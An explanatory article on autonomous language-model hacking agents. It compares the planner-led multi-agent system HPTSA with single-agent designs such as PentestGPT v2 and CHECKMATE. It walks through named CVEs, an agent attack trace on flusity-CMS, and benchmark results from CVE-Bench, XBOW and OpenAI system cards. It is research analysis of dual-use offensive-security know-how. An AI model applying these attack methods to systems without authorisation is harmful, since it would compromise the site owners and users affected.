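# Planner-led teams of language-model agents against web vulnerabilities the model has not seen

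## Web vulnerabilities, hacking agents and the problem of finding a flaw unaided

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and software tools carry them out. In a planner-led team, one agent explores the target and plans, and others carry out the tasks it sets. In June 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that a team of this kind, running on OpenAI's model GPT-4, could break into real web applications through flaws that nobody had described to it. The result matters because an attacker who needs no description of a flaw does not have to wait for someone to publish one. The peer-reviewed version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, appeared in March 2026.

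The problem came from the same group's work two months earlier. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a single agent that exploited most of its targets when given a description of the flaw, but almost none without one. Understanding that gap requires some terms from computer security and AI.

### Flaws, exploits and the public catalogue

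The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that someone could exploit or trigger. In web software, the weakness is usually a mistake in the code. Zhu and colleagues define exploiting a vulnerability as both detecting it and taking the actions that make use of it, so a tool that only reports a flaw has not exploited it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

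Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. NIST's *common vulnerabilities and exposures* defines an entry as an identification number, a description and at least one public reference. According to Fang and colleagues, whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker, the maker gets a chance to write a patch, and many flaws are then added to the catalogue. Many organisations are slow to install patches, so their software stays open to attack while anyone can read about its flaws.

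A CVE entry concerns one flaw in one product, while a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of flaw. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a type gets a CWE number and a specific publicly known flaw gets a CVE number. The distinction matters here because a language model can have read a great deal about a type of flaw and nothing about the instance in front of it. Instances of old types still do damage, and Zhu and colleagues point to a 2021 attack on Microsoft through a type of flaw that security researchers had known for years.

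Four types come up again and again in the experiments:

- Cross-site scripting, as defined in MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, is a site's failure to neutralise one user's input before placing it in a page that other users load.
- SQL injection is a similar failure with a database command, so that text which should have been plain data becomes part of the instruction the database runs.
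- In cross-site request forgery, as MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* explains, a malicious site gets a visitor's browser to send a request, complete with the visitor's login credentials, to another site, which acts on it as if the visitor had meant it.
- Server-side template injection, which has its own entry in MITRE's *CWE-1336*, happens when a template engine, the software that fills page layouts with content, treats a user's input as commands and runs them on the server.

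These are all ordinary flaws. The first three take the top three places in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue of weakness types.

### What a single agent does, and what it can hold in view

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Most of the hacking agents in this literature run a loop called ReAct. The model writes an action, such as opening a page or submitting a form, and the scaffold performs it and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it is finished or fills its context window.

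At each step the model works only from the text in its context: the instructions, the record of what it has done so far, and whatever the tools have returned. The context has a maximum length, and web pages fill it quickly. In the April 2024 experiments, the model read about 347,000 tokens (word fragments) in an average run and wrote about 1,700, because many of the tools returned whole web pages or long terminal logs. Some pages exceeded the size limit on tool output, so the agent had to pick out buttons and forms without reading the whole page. Zhu and colleagues regard the limited context as a basic handicap for a lone agent, which must use it to explore the site, plan the attack and carry it out.

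A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says its training data contains nothing. Experimenters like to use post-cutoff vulnerabilities, meaning flaws published after that date, because the model cannot have memorised the published entry if the stated date is right. However, the model may still know about the type of flaw, and an agent with a search tool could look up the entry.

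### Two settings and two ways of counting

Researchers test these agents in two settings. In the with-description setting, they tell the agent what the flaw is, typically by giving it the text of the CVE entry. In the no-description setting, they give it the target and leave it to find the flaw. Several papers call these the one-day and zero-day settings, though the name "zero-day" is disputed.

They also measure success in two ways. Pass at 1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass at 5 is the share of targets that the agent exploits at least once in five attempts. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, pass at 5 would equal 1 − (1 − p)^5, so a pass at 1 of 40% would imply a pass at 5 of 92%. In practice, agents exploit some targets nearly every time and others never, so five attempts help less than the formula predicts.

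Zhu and colleagues use pass at 5 as their main measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if failed attempts cost the attacker little and the defender doesn't notice them. Pass at 1 is a better guide to an agent's reliability and expense. Fang and colleagues, for example, divided an average cost of $3.52 per run by a 40% success rate to get $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with their rough estimate of $25 for a human expert.

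### The April 2024 study

Before April 2024, the Illinois group had tested its agents on mock websites built for practice. The best agent exploited 73.3% of the vulnerabilities in the test, according to the university's own account (Adams, 2024). It was still unclear whether agents would have similar success with real software.

Fang and colleagues assembled a test set of 15 known vulnerabilities. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue, and the other was ACIDRain, an attack that exploits how databases handle simultaneous requests. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers used only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce in an isolated environment, which ruled out many candidates. Most of the 15 were web flaws, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and in container management software. Eight were rated high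 or critical in severity. Eleven dated from after 6 November 2023, which the researchers give as GPT-4's knowledge cutoff.

The agent was only 91 lines of code built around the ReAct loop, with a browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a way to run code. It had no separate planner and could not launch other agents. The researchers ran it with ten different models and judged success by hand.

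When given the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities within five attempts (a pass at 5 of 86.7%), and its pass at 1 was 40%. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source ones, exploited none. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on some types of target, which included several of the 15. One of GPT-4's two failures probably occurred because the site relied on JavaScript for navigation and the agent kept trying to use buttons that were not yet available. The other probably occurred because the flaw's detailed description was in Chinese, while the agent's instructions were in English. GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven post-cutoff vulnerabilities, so memory of the published entries does not explain the result.

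The 87% figure soon drew criticism. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the paper's conclusions within the month and stressed that the test set was small and the flaws were public. Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, told Gregory (2024) that the figure might be an overstatement. His doubt has some merit, since the same agent failed in six attempts out of ten even when given a description of the flaw.

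When the researchers removed the description, GPT-4's pass at 5 fell from 86.7% to 7%, or from 13 of the 15 targets to one. The sample is small enough that a single target moves the score by almost seven points, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it.

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 targets, and it exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw were the only difficulty, it would probably have exploited most of them. One possible explanation is that the lone agent needed luck both to find the flaw and to exploit it in the same run. If it found the right flaw in only one of its five attempts at a target, it had only one chance to exploit it. At a 40% success rate per chance, five such targets would yield two exploits on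 average, which is close to the one observed.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 could find 55.6% of the post-cutoff vulnerabilities. No whole number out of eleven gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, and the agent exploited nine post-cutoff vulnerabilities when given a description. If nine is the denominator, all five of the flaws it identified came after the cutoff, and it found them without having seen their entries in training.

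### The diagnosis

Fang and colleagues examined individual runs to see why the agent did so badly alone. One target, a content management system, required a combination of request forgery and code execution. Without a description of the flaw, the agent began sensibly by listing possible attacks, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It then tried variations of one type and did not return to the list when they failed. Its instructions had encouraged it to try different approaches, so a lack of instruction was apparently not the cause.

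The action counts support the same conclusion. The agent took slightly fewer actions without the vulnerability description than with it, averaging 21.3 against 24.3, although searching a whole application for an unknown flaw should take many more steps than looking for a known one. The researchers suspected that the context length was partly responsible, and suggested that a planning mechanism and subagents might help. Zhu and colleagues later gave much the same diagnosis, that a single agent has trouble backtracking to try another type of vulnerability once it has attempted one.

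This account is plausible, but in April 2024 it was still a hypothesis. It was based on the researchers' interpretation of runs by one model in one scaffold, and they had not built a version with a planner for comparison. A longer context or a better model might have fixed the same problems.

If an agent cannot drop one line of attack and take up another, a planner can assign each line to a different specialist agent, so that no single agent has to switch. The group built a system on this idea, reported in June, to test whether a team could do what the lone agent could not. Even if the team succeeded, its structure might not be the reason, because a team also tends to bring more attempts, computation and reference material, any of which might help a single agent too.

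A success would also leave open whether the agents could find flaws that nobody knows of. All 14 targets in the team experiment had public CVE entries, dated from February to May 2024, and four had already been used in the April study. The agents had no description of these flaws, but the experimenters had chosen each one and could exploit it by hand. Accounts of the research have often confused flaws unknown to the agents with flaws unknown to everyone. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* used "zero-day" in its headline for flaws that were public and that, by its own account, GPT-4 could exploit effectively only with the full CVE description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) wrongly describes the team's targets as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". It is difficult for an agent to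 find, unaided, a flaw that someone else has already found and confirmed, but in software where no one has yet found a flaw, there may be nothing to find.

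## The case for teams: a planner, a manager and specialist agents

The Illinois researchers split the work among several agents because a lone agent has limited context and struggles to drop a failed approach. Their system, HPTSA (Hierarchical Planning and Task-Specific Agents), has a planner that explores the site and decides what to attack, a manager that chooses which specialist agent to use, and specialists that carry out the attacks.

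### Why dividing the work might help

Part of the context problem is that the text an agent has to read grows faster than the number of actions it takes. Suppose that the model rereads its whole record before each action, and that each action adds one page of text. An agent that takes n actions then reads n(n + 1)/2 pages, so one agent taking 40 actions reads 820 pages. Four agents that take ten actions each, starting from empty records, read 220 pages between them, and none reads more than ten pages at a time. In practice the reduction is smaller, because each agent has to log in, find its way around the site again, and be told what the others have learned.

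A single agent would have trouble switching between attacks even if its context were unlimited. In a team, the supervising agent decides when to give up on SQL injection, so the SQL injection specialist doesn't have to. That decision may be no easier for the supervisor, which ran on the same GPT-4 as the other agents in the original experiments. But the supervisor can work from a short summary of what each specialist did, without dozens of web pages in its context.

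Daniel Kang, the computer scientist who worked on both Illinois studies, made a broader case for teams in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). He thought HPTSA might become a foundational technology, arguing that agents with small tasks solve problems better and more cheaply than one agent with an extremely complicated task. The claim about cost is doubtful, since an average HPTSA run cost slightly more than an average run of the April agent.

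By January 2024, software developers were making similar arguments outside security. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024), an introduction to multi-agent designs in the library that HPTSA later used, argues that an agent is more likely to succeed when it has a focused task than when it must choose among dozens of tools. It adds that each agent can have its own instructions, and that a developer can test and improve one agent without breaking the rest.

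A later system, H-Pentest, also uses a supervisor to rescue a stuck agent. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), the supervisor periodically reviews the attack and sends corrections to get the working agent out of blind trial and error. It steps in during the work, whereas HPTSA's manager acts on the results of finished runs.

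Using a team does not seem to fix these faults by itself. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of different agent designs in penetration testing, found that looping, lost context and misuse of tools persisted across all of them. Success depended less on architecture than on whether the system had certain functions, such as keeping its context coherent and recovering from errors. Agents in a team can also fail to coordinate. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an analysis of 28 systems, found that developers had built existing designs around the limitations of specific models, which fairly describes how HPTSA came about.

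### How HPTSA works

The planner begins an attack by exploring the website, then decides which kinds of vulnerability to try and on which pages. In Zhu and colleagues' example, it might conclude that the login page looks open to attack and tell the manager to concentrate there.

The manager chooses a specialist for each task and does no hacking itself. It bases the choice on a description of what each specialist can do, so it might choose the SQL injection specialist for a page that queries a database. When the specialist finishes, the manager summarises the outcome. It can then send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or call a different one.

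It is unclear how much information a second specialist receives about the first one's work. In the June 2024 preprint of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, the manager runs other agents "with information from the previous runs". The 2026 version omits those words, although the manager still retrieves that information.

Four of the six specialists handle particular classes of vulnerability, and the other two have wider duties. The last column of the table counts the experiment's 14 targets, grouped by the researchers' own descriptions of the flaws.

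| Specialist | Tool of its own | Reference documents listed | Targets of that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | None | 4 | 4 |
| SQL injection | sqlmap | 4 | 3 |
| Cross-site request forgery | None | 4 | 2 |
| Server-side template injection | None | 2 | 0 |
| ZAP | The ZAP scanner | None | Any class |
| General web hacking | None | 1 | Any class |

All six specialist agents can use a terminal, file tools and Playwright, which lets a program operate a web browser. The ZAP specialist also has ZAP, a scanner that tests running web applications for weaknesses. The SQL specialist has sqlmap, which automates the search for SQL injection flaws. It lacked sqlmap in 2024 because some of the tool's tests depend on timing and could not work within the ten-minute limit of OpenAI's Assistants service, on which the agents ran.

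The researchers gathered the reference documents from the web by hand and aimed for variety. They report five or six documents per agent, but their appendix lists at most four for any agent. The documents are books, tutorials, papers and conference talks, and each covers a class of flaw, as a general introduction to cross-site scripting does. Each agent also has written instructions based on a common template, which the researchers adapted to each vulnerability by adding details such as a user account.

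Five of the 14 targets belong to none of the four specialist classes. They include a ticketing system that lets users see other users' data and a shop that gives out customers' invoices. The team has to rely on its general agent or the scanner for these five, so it loses much of the advantage of specialisation. The template injection specialist has no target in its class. This makes the task a little more realistic, because at least one of the manager's options is never useful.

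The last part of the design shortens the web pages that the agents read. The researchers noticed that page code made up the vast majority of the text the model was reading, so they removed elements such as images and styling before passing a page to an agent. They say they did this to save money, but shorter pages also leave more room in the context.

Of these features, only the planner, the manager and the division into specialists require a team. A single agent could also use the trimmed pages, the reference documents, the scanner and sqlmap.

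### An attack on flusity-CMS

The fullest published record of HPTSA at work is a trace of its attack on flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites. The experiment's 14 targets include two catalogued flaws in this program. One is a request forgery flaw in the function that adds menus. An administrator who opens a malicious file while logged in can unknowingly create a new menu. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists this flaw for version 2.33. The other, a cross-site scripting flaw in the gallery feature, affects versions up to 2.45, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27757* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A single copy of version 2.33 could therefore contain both.

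The trace shows how a team dealt with the menu flaw, on which Fang and colleagues had seen the lone agent get stuck in April.

The supervising agent first called the cross-site scripting (XSS) specialist, with generic instructions to look for XSS. On its first run, the specialist logged in with the account it had received but stopped early, without opening the administration page, and returned a list of things to try. On the second run, it opened the administration page and published a post containing a script, which exploited an XSS flaw other than the catalogued one. On the third, it did this again, then went to the gallery and exploited the catalogued flaw.

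The SQL specialist ran next, again with generic instructions, and all three of its runs failed. The first attacked the login page. The second did the same, then logged in normally and tried the page for creating posts. The third attacked the login page again, then the post and language search features of the administration page.

The request forgery specialist went last, this time with narrower instructions to concentrate on the menus and actions available on the administration page. On its first run, it created a menu in the ordinary way and checked that the menu existed. It then built an attack that would make an administrator's browser repeat those steps, which exploited the catalogued flaw. On its second and third runs, it tried the same approach with creating posts and failed both times.

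Zhu and colleagues conclude that HPTSA can combine information from different runs. They point to the second scripting run, which focused on a page the first had missed, and to the narrower instructions for the request forgery specialist, which they attribute to the SQL runs. They compare this to how an expert human tester behaves.

The narrower instructions are better evidence that the supervisor used earlier results, but they have other possible explanations. The supervisor first named the administration page in the third assignment, after several specialists had been there. An administration page is an obvious target for request forgery because it holds a site's most powerful actions, and a model that knew this could have given the same instruction without reading any earlier results. The planner might also have found the page when it first explored the site.

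The improvement between runs is harder to interpret. Each scripting run reached further into the site than the one before, and so did each SQL run. If the runs were independent and each reached a different distance, three runs would fall in ascending order one time in six, and both sets would do so one time in 36. That favours some kind of memory, but less strongly than the figure suggests, because the researchers chose this trace as an illustration and the success came first in the request forgery runs. The memory might also not be the manager's, since a specialist that kept its own notes between runs would improve in the same way.

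Retries alone could also have produced the successes. If each scripting run had a one-in-three chance of exploiting the gallery flaw and no run learned from the others, at least one of three runs would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)^3). Zhu and colleagues describe another target similarly: the page-monitoring program changedetection.io, whose flaw is on one particular page. Several runs never reached that page, and retries helped the team get there.

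Some details suggest that the manager did not learn steadily from earlier work. By the time it called the SQL specialist, two scripting runs had explored the administration page, yet its instructions were still generic and the first SQL run never got past the login page. After the request forgery specialist had succeeded with a menu, its next two runs went to the post page instead. Each specialist also ran exactly three times, whatever the results, which looks more like a fixed schedule than a series of decisions. Continuing after a success could still make sense, because the agents did not know which flaw the researchers had in mind and there might have been others to find. Tenable's *CVE-2024-25419* (2024), an entry from a security company's database, records a similar request forgery flaw in this version of flusity, in the function that updates menus. An agent that tried the menus one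 after another would therefore have had a fair chance of success without help from earlier runs.

The text that passed between the agents would settle the question. LangChain describes one common arrangement in which each agent keeps its own working record and adds only its final response to a shared one. If HPTSA worked like this, the list of ideas that ended the first scripting run would have reached the manager, and the manager could have used it to direct the second. However, the published trace contains only summaries of what each agent did. The researchers withheld their code and prompts because OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the manager's instructions changed from run to run, or why.

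The trace is also hard to match to the design. The planner is supposed to choose the vulnerability types and pages before any agent attacks, but the trace begins with a "supervisor agent" sending out generic instructions. It is unclear whether this agent is the planner or the manager. The specialists did most of the visible exploring themselves, and the scripting specialist found the gallery on its third visit.

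The trace does show that the team did not get stuck on a failed approach. Much like the lone agent in April, the SQL specialist tried one version of SQL injection after another, but this did no harm because a different agent took over afterwards. This supports dividing attacks by type. It is weaker evidence for using an intelligent manager, because a simple program that called each specialist in turn would also have avoided getting stuck.

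### Two failures, and the limits of the planner

Zhu and colleagues say HPTSA failed on two of its targets mainly because it had trouble finding the vulnerable part of each site.

One was alf.io, an open-source ticket reservation system. According to *CVE-2024-25635 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the owner of one organisation on the system could use a particular web address to see details of other organisations' owners, including their API keys, which give programs access to an account. The address belongs to an interface meant for other software. No page of the site mentions it, and neither does alf.io's public documentation, which the agents did not have anyway. None of the class specialists covers this type of flaw, so the general agent handled it, but it could not find the address.

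The same flaw was among the 15 targets in the April study. Fang and colleagues gave the lone agent the public description, which includes the vulnerable address, and the agent exploited the flaw, though it needed about 35 actions on average. GPT-4 could therefore carry out the attack once it knew where to look, but a team of GPT-4 agents without the description could not find the address.

The other failure was a SQL injection flaw in SourceCodester's Employee Task Management System. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-33247* (2024) describes it in one line that names the vulnerable administration page. Zhu and colleagues call the route to the flaw "not easily discoverable", a weaker claim than the one they make about alf.io, where the address appears nowhere on the site. They add that the vulnerable page in the task management system has no visible input fields. An agent looking for SQL injection usually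 starts with a text box, so it might find nothing to attack even if it reached this page.

Here the team failed even though it had a specialist for the right class of flaw, with matching documents and a tool. HPTSA's manager can assign work only on pages that an agent has found. If the planner and the specialists all miss the vulnerable page, neither better coordination nor another attempt by the same method will help. The design is much better suited to a site with many visible features and an unknown type of flaw than to one where the flaw is hidden.

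The researchers suggest assigning the specialists to specific types of pages and having them look for addresses that are hard to reach, "either by brute force or other techniques". Brute force here means trying many possible addresses to see which exist. H-Pentest, the later system in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, takes a step in this direction by running a conventional vulnerability scanner before its supervisor makes a plan, so the plan doesn't depend only on what an agent noticed while browsing. A lone agent could use the scanner's output just as well.

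These two failures may not be typical. HPTSA failed to exploit about eight of the 14 targets within five attempts, and Zhu and colleagues explain only these two. In some of the others, the agents may have found the right page but failed to exploit it.

### What the researchers claim is new

In the 2024 preprint, the researchers said that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first real-world AI agent system to use hierarchical planning and task-specific agents. In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues replaced this general claim with more specific ones about how HPTSA differs from earlier teams of agents.

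The researchers first distinguish HPTSA from earlier systems by its structure. Many earlier systems are linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. They put MetaGPT, a general-purpose system they also tested against HPTSA, in this group. In HPTSA, a manager can call on any of several specialists, which the researchers believe allows more thorough exploration. This suits the problem because attacks on a website are mostly alternatives, and a scripting attack doesn't need anything from a failed SQL injection.

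They also claim that HPTSA is new in choosing its agents as it goes along, whereas earlier systems followed a set order or repeated a fixed cycle. In their view, complex attacks need this flexibility because they may combine skills from several areas. The flusity trace is a weak example of such a combination, because its three specialists worked one after another on separate attacks and neither of the two successes depended on another agent's exploit.

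The branching structure and the flexible choice of agents both existed as general ideas before HPTSA. In January 2024, five months before the preprint, LangChain published examples of an "agent supervisor" that directs work to individual agents and of "hierarchical agent teams" in which those agents can themselves be teams. HPTSA connects its agents with a library from LangChain. The researchers' contribution was to apply such a structure to hacking, add specialist agents and test it on real vulnerabilities. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier multi-agent system had carried out meaningful exploits.

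Zhu and colleagues also say that HPTSA lets its hacker agents explore and run code as they see fit instead of giving them straightforward directives, whereas some earlier systems assign each agent a task. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, in which one of the manager's main functions is to send specialists back with more detailed instructions. Their proposed fix for the failures is also to force specialists onto particular types of pages. They presumably mean that the manager says where to look and the specialist chooses the method, but that differs only in degree from assigning each agent a task. The flusity trace does not show which approach works better, because the scripting specialist had generic instructions, the request forgery specialist had narrower ones, and each exploited its catalogued flaw in one run out of three.

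## The case for a single agent with a strong model and good tools

The Illinois researchers built a hierarchy because GPT-4 had a short context and kept repeating failed attacks. A critic could argue that if these faults were specific to GPT-4, a later model with a longer context and better judgement should not have them, and a single agent in a plain loop should do as well as the team. The hierarchy would then add only expense and more places for the work to go wrong.

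The critic's position combines four claims, which need separate evidence:

- The model matters more than the scaffold.
- A scanner or an injection tool does the decisive work, whichever agent runs it.
- Teams win by spending more tokens and making more attempts.
- Agents lose information when they hand work to one another.

### The model and the scaffold

The clearest evidence for the first claim comes from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which tested five existing systems, three of them teams of agents, with several models. On XBOW, a set of 104 web security challenges, the systems completed between 27% and 39% of tasks with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the worst system with GPT-5 beat the best system with GPT-4o.

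The paper concludes that the advantages of particular designs shrink as models improve, and that dividing work into roles made up for models that followed instructions poorly. Its figures only partly support this. The gap between the best and worst systems fell only from 12 percentage points to nine. The best team led AutoPT, the only autonomous single agent among the five systems, by 11 points with GPT-4o and by the same margin, 61% to 50%, with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

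The critic has better evidence in the paper's ablation, where GPT-5.2 with only a command line and simple prompting completed 54% of the XBOW tasks. This setup took almost no effort to design, but it beat AutoPT and came within seven percentage points of the best team.

The researchers then gave this plain agent typed interfaces to 38 security tools, which raised its score to 68%. Adding a planner raised it to 77%, and adding a memory that stores discovered facts outside the context raised it to 85%. The complete system, PentestGPT v2, is still a single agent. Its scaffold added 31 points with the model held fixed, whereas replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 added no more than 27 points on XBOW to any of the older systems. The model may matter more than the choice between a team and a single agent, but these figures do not show that it matters more than the scaffold.

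The planner is interesting because it tackles the trouble that the April 2024 agent had in switching between attacks. PentestGPT v2 keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each branch a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 across the active branches. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context already used, and S is the branch's past success rate. The agent returns to exploring when the score is high and attacks when it is low. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the branch. For example, a branch might have the longest estimated route (H = 1), only a speculative lead (E = 0.3), a context 70% full (C = 0.7) and a smoothed success rate of 0.2 after three failures (S = 0.2). Its score is 0.81, so the agent drops it.

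On 13 practice machines, PentestGPT v2 took 5.1 steps on average before changing direction, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT, and explored more than twice as many branches. Software can therefore signal when a lone agent should change direction, without a manager or specialists. However, on the one machine it failed to break into, PentestGPT v2 found the right service but followed the rule and dropped that branch after three failed attempts, because the score does not separate hopeless approaches from unfamiliar ones.

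These results also make it less likely that a plain loop will soon be enough. GPT-5.2 was far stronger than GPT-4 and still benefited from an external planner. A longer context does not fully solve the problem either, because accuracy in the paper's tests fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

### Why both sides can cite CHECKMATE

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (December 2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues reported one result that supports critics of planning and another that supports its defenders. They drew 120 targets at random from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software set up for practice. They measured progress by eleven milestones, from finding the services on a machine to taking full control and stealing credentials.

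Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, beat every earlier system in the test when it ran on the Sonnet 4.5 model. The researchers gave it only a description of the task and a standard set of security tools. It performed strongly up to the seventh milestone, an interactive session on the target. The four purpose-built systems, including the multi-agent system CAI, rarely got past the fourth milestone, which is obtaining a way to exploit the flaw.

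The older systems did not all run on Sonnet 4.5, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the scaffold. To separate the two factors, Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in another scaffold, OpenInterpreter, and ran Claude Code with another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness, the third milestone, on any target. Claude Code's success thus depended on both its model and its scaffold. Some of the drop in performance may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of hacking skill, since the altered agents sometimes stopped and waited for instructions from a person.

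Claude Code still had trouble sticking to a plan. It would download an exploit, abandon it and start writing another for a different target. The researchers therefore built CHECKMATE, which takes planning away from the language model and gives most of it to a classical planner, a much older kind of AI program. Such a planner knows what must be true before each action and what the action will change. In CHECKMATE, it works in a cycle:

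1. The planner lists every action that the known facts allow.
2. A language model picks one, and an agent carries it out.
3. The system turns the result into new facts, using a language model where the output has no fixed format.
4. The planner updates its list, so that identifying a web application, for example, makes the relevant tests for that application available.

CHECKMATE reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts, and its success rate was over 20% higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CHECKMATE cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. When the researchers ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

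CHECKMATE supports HPTSA's separation of planning from execution but does not test its division of the attack among specialists. Even a strong agent wandered until something else did the planning, which favors HPTSA's use of a separate planner. However, CHECKMATE's planner is not a language-model agent, and an off-the-shelf product beat systems designed for hacking. Both facts weaken the case for teams of agents.

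### How much the tools contribute

CHECKMATE's 20% gain may not all come from planning, because the system also supplied ready-made commands for specialist tools. Claude Code had access to such tools but often wrote its own scripts instead. On one target, an old version of a messaging program, Claude Code took 26 steps, while CHECKMATE took three: scanning the machine, confirming the program's version and running an existing exploit for that version. Good planning led CHECKMATE to the exploit, but it didn't have to do the difficult work of writing one.

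Wang and colleagues tried to give Claude Code similar help without the planner. One variant could search a library of more than 14,000 exploit modules, scripts and scanning templates. Another kept a structured plan in a file. CHECKMATE was still the cheapest and fastest on the 20 tasks in this comparison. However, the researchers did not test the ready-made commands without the planner, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

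The ablation of PentestGPT v2 separates the effect of tools from that of the planner and memory. The tool interfaces added 14 points on XBOW, the largest single improvement. On GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines, the agent broke into two machines with or without them, and it needed the planner and memory to reach four. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* attributes this difference to the length of the attacks, since XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps and attacks on GOAD take five to ten. HPTSA's targets, single flaws in web applications, are closer to XBOW's tasks, so tools should matter a great deal in any comparison between HPTSA and a lone agent.

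Tools are not enough on their own, as the failure of ZAP and Metasploit in the April 2024 study suggests. An agent has to decide where to aim a tool and how to interpret its output. The second claim is therefore best read as a requirement that a fair test give a lone agent every tool the team has.

### OpenAI's 90%

The most striking figure in favor of a single agent comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of single attempts, averaged over three runs, on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 real web vulnerabilities that had all long been public. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, succeeded in 87%. GPT-5.3-Codex was given neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code.

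OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, its score would have been 76.5%. That score is also measured at pass at 1, which is a harder standard than pass at 5.

It is less certain that a single agent achieved this. OpenAI does not name the scaffold it used for CVE-Bench. For a set of hacking puzzles in the same report, it gave the model a Linux machine with common security tools and software for running commands. OpenAI mentions no planner or specialists for either test, which suggests a single agent with ordinary tools. But it did not test a team for comparison, so the result cannot rule out that a team would have done better.

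It does show that the model needed little help with flaws of this kind, which OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. Later scores have changed little. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on the same 34 tasks, and later that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than previous models. With scores this high, a team could improve on a lone agent by ten points at most, so CVE-Bench is no longer a good way to compare the two when they use the strongest models.

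In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound and says that other scaffolding might reveal more capability. The models have also continued to improve, and GPT-6 Astra is the first that OpenAI rates as having reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

### Attempts and tokens

One attempt by a team can include many runs by individual agents. HPTSA's attack on flusity-CMS, for example, involved nine specialist runs. Comparing a team with a single agent over the same number of attempts therefore favours the team. A fair comparison would also give both the same number of tokens.

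Extra tokens can improve performance substantially. The UK AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its narrower tasks, and performance was still improving at that limit, according to OpenAI. The limit is more than 140 times what the Illinois group's single agent read in an average run in April 2024. A team that uses more tokens could therefore score higher even if its structure contributed nothing.

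Running the same agent repeatedly is less useful. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately minimal agent 16 times on each target, using four models whose weights or interfaces are publicly available. On CVE-Bench without descriptions, increasing the number of attempts from four to 16 raised the agent's score by at most 0.6 points with any model.

They also tested existing teams. T-Agent is the version of the HPTSA design used on CVE-Bench. VulnBot divides a penetration test into phases, and they ran it on the 33 tasks of the AutoPenBench benchmark. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved within four attempts, first by the minimal agent and then by the team.

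| Model | CVE-Bench, no description (T-Agent) | CVE-Bench, with description (T-Agent) | AutoPenBench (VulnBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7 / 17.5 | 24.8 / 20.0 | 50.3 / 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.8 / 35.0 | 34.5 / 37.5 | 60.3 / 39.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.9 / 20.0 | 24.6 / 32.5 | 41.2 / 33.3 |
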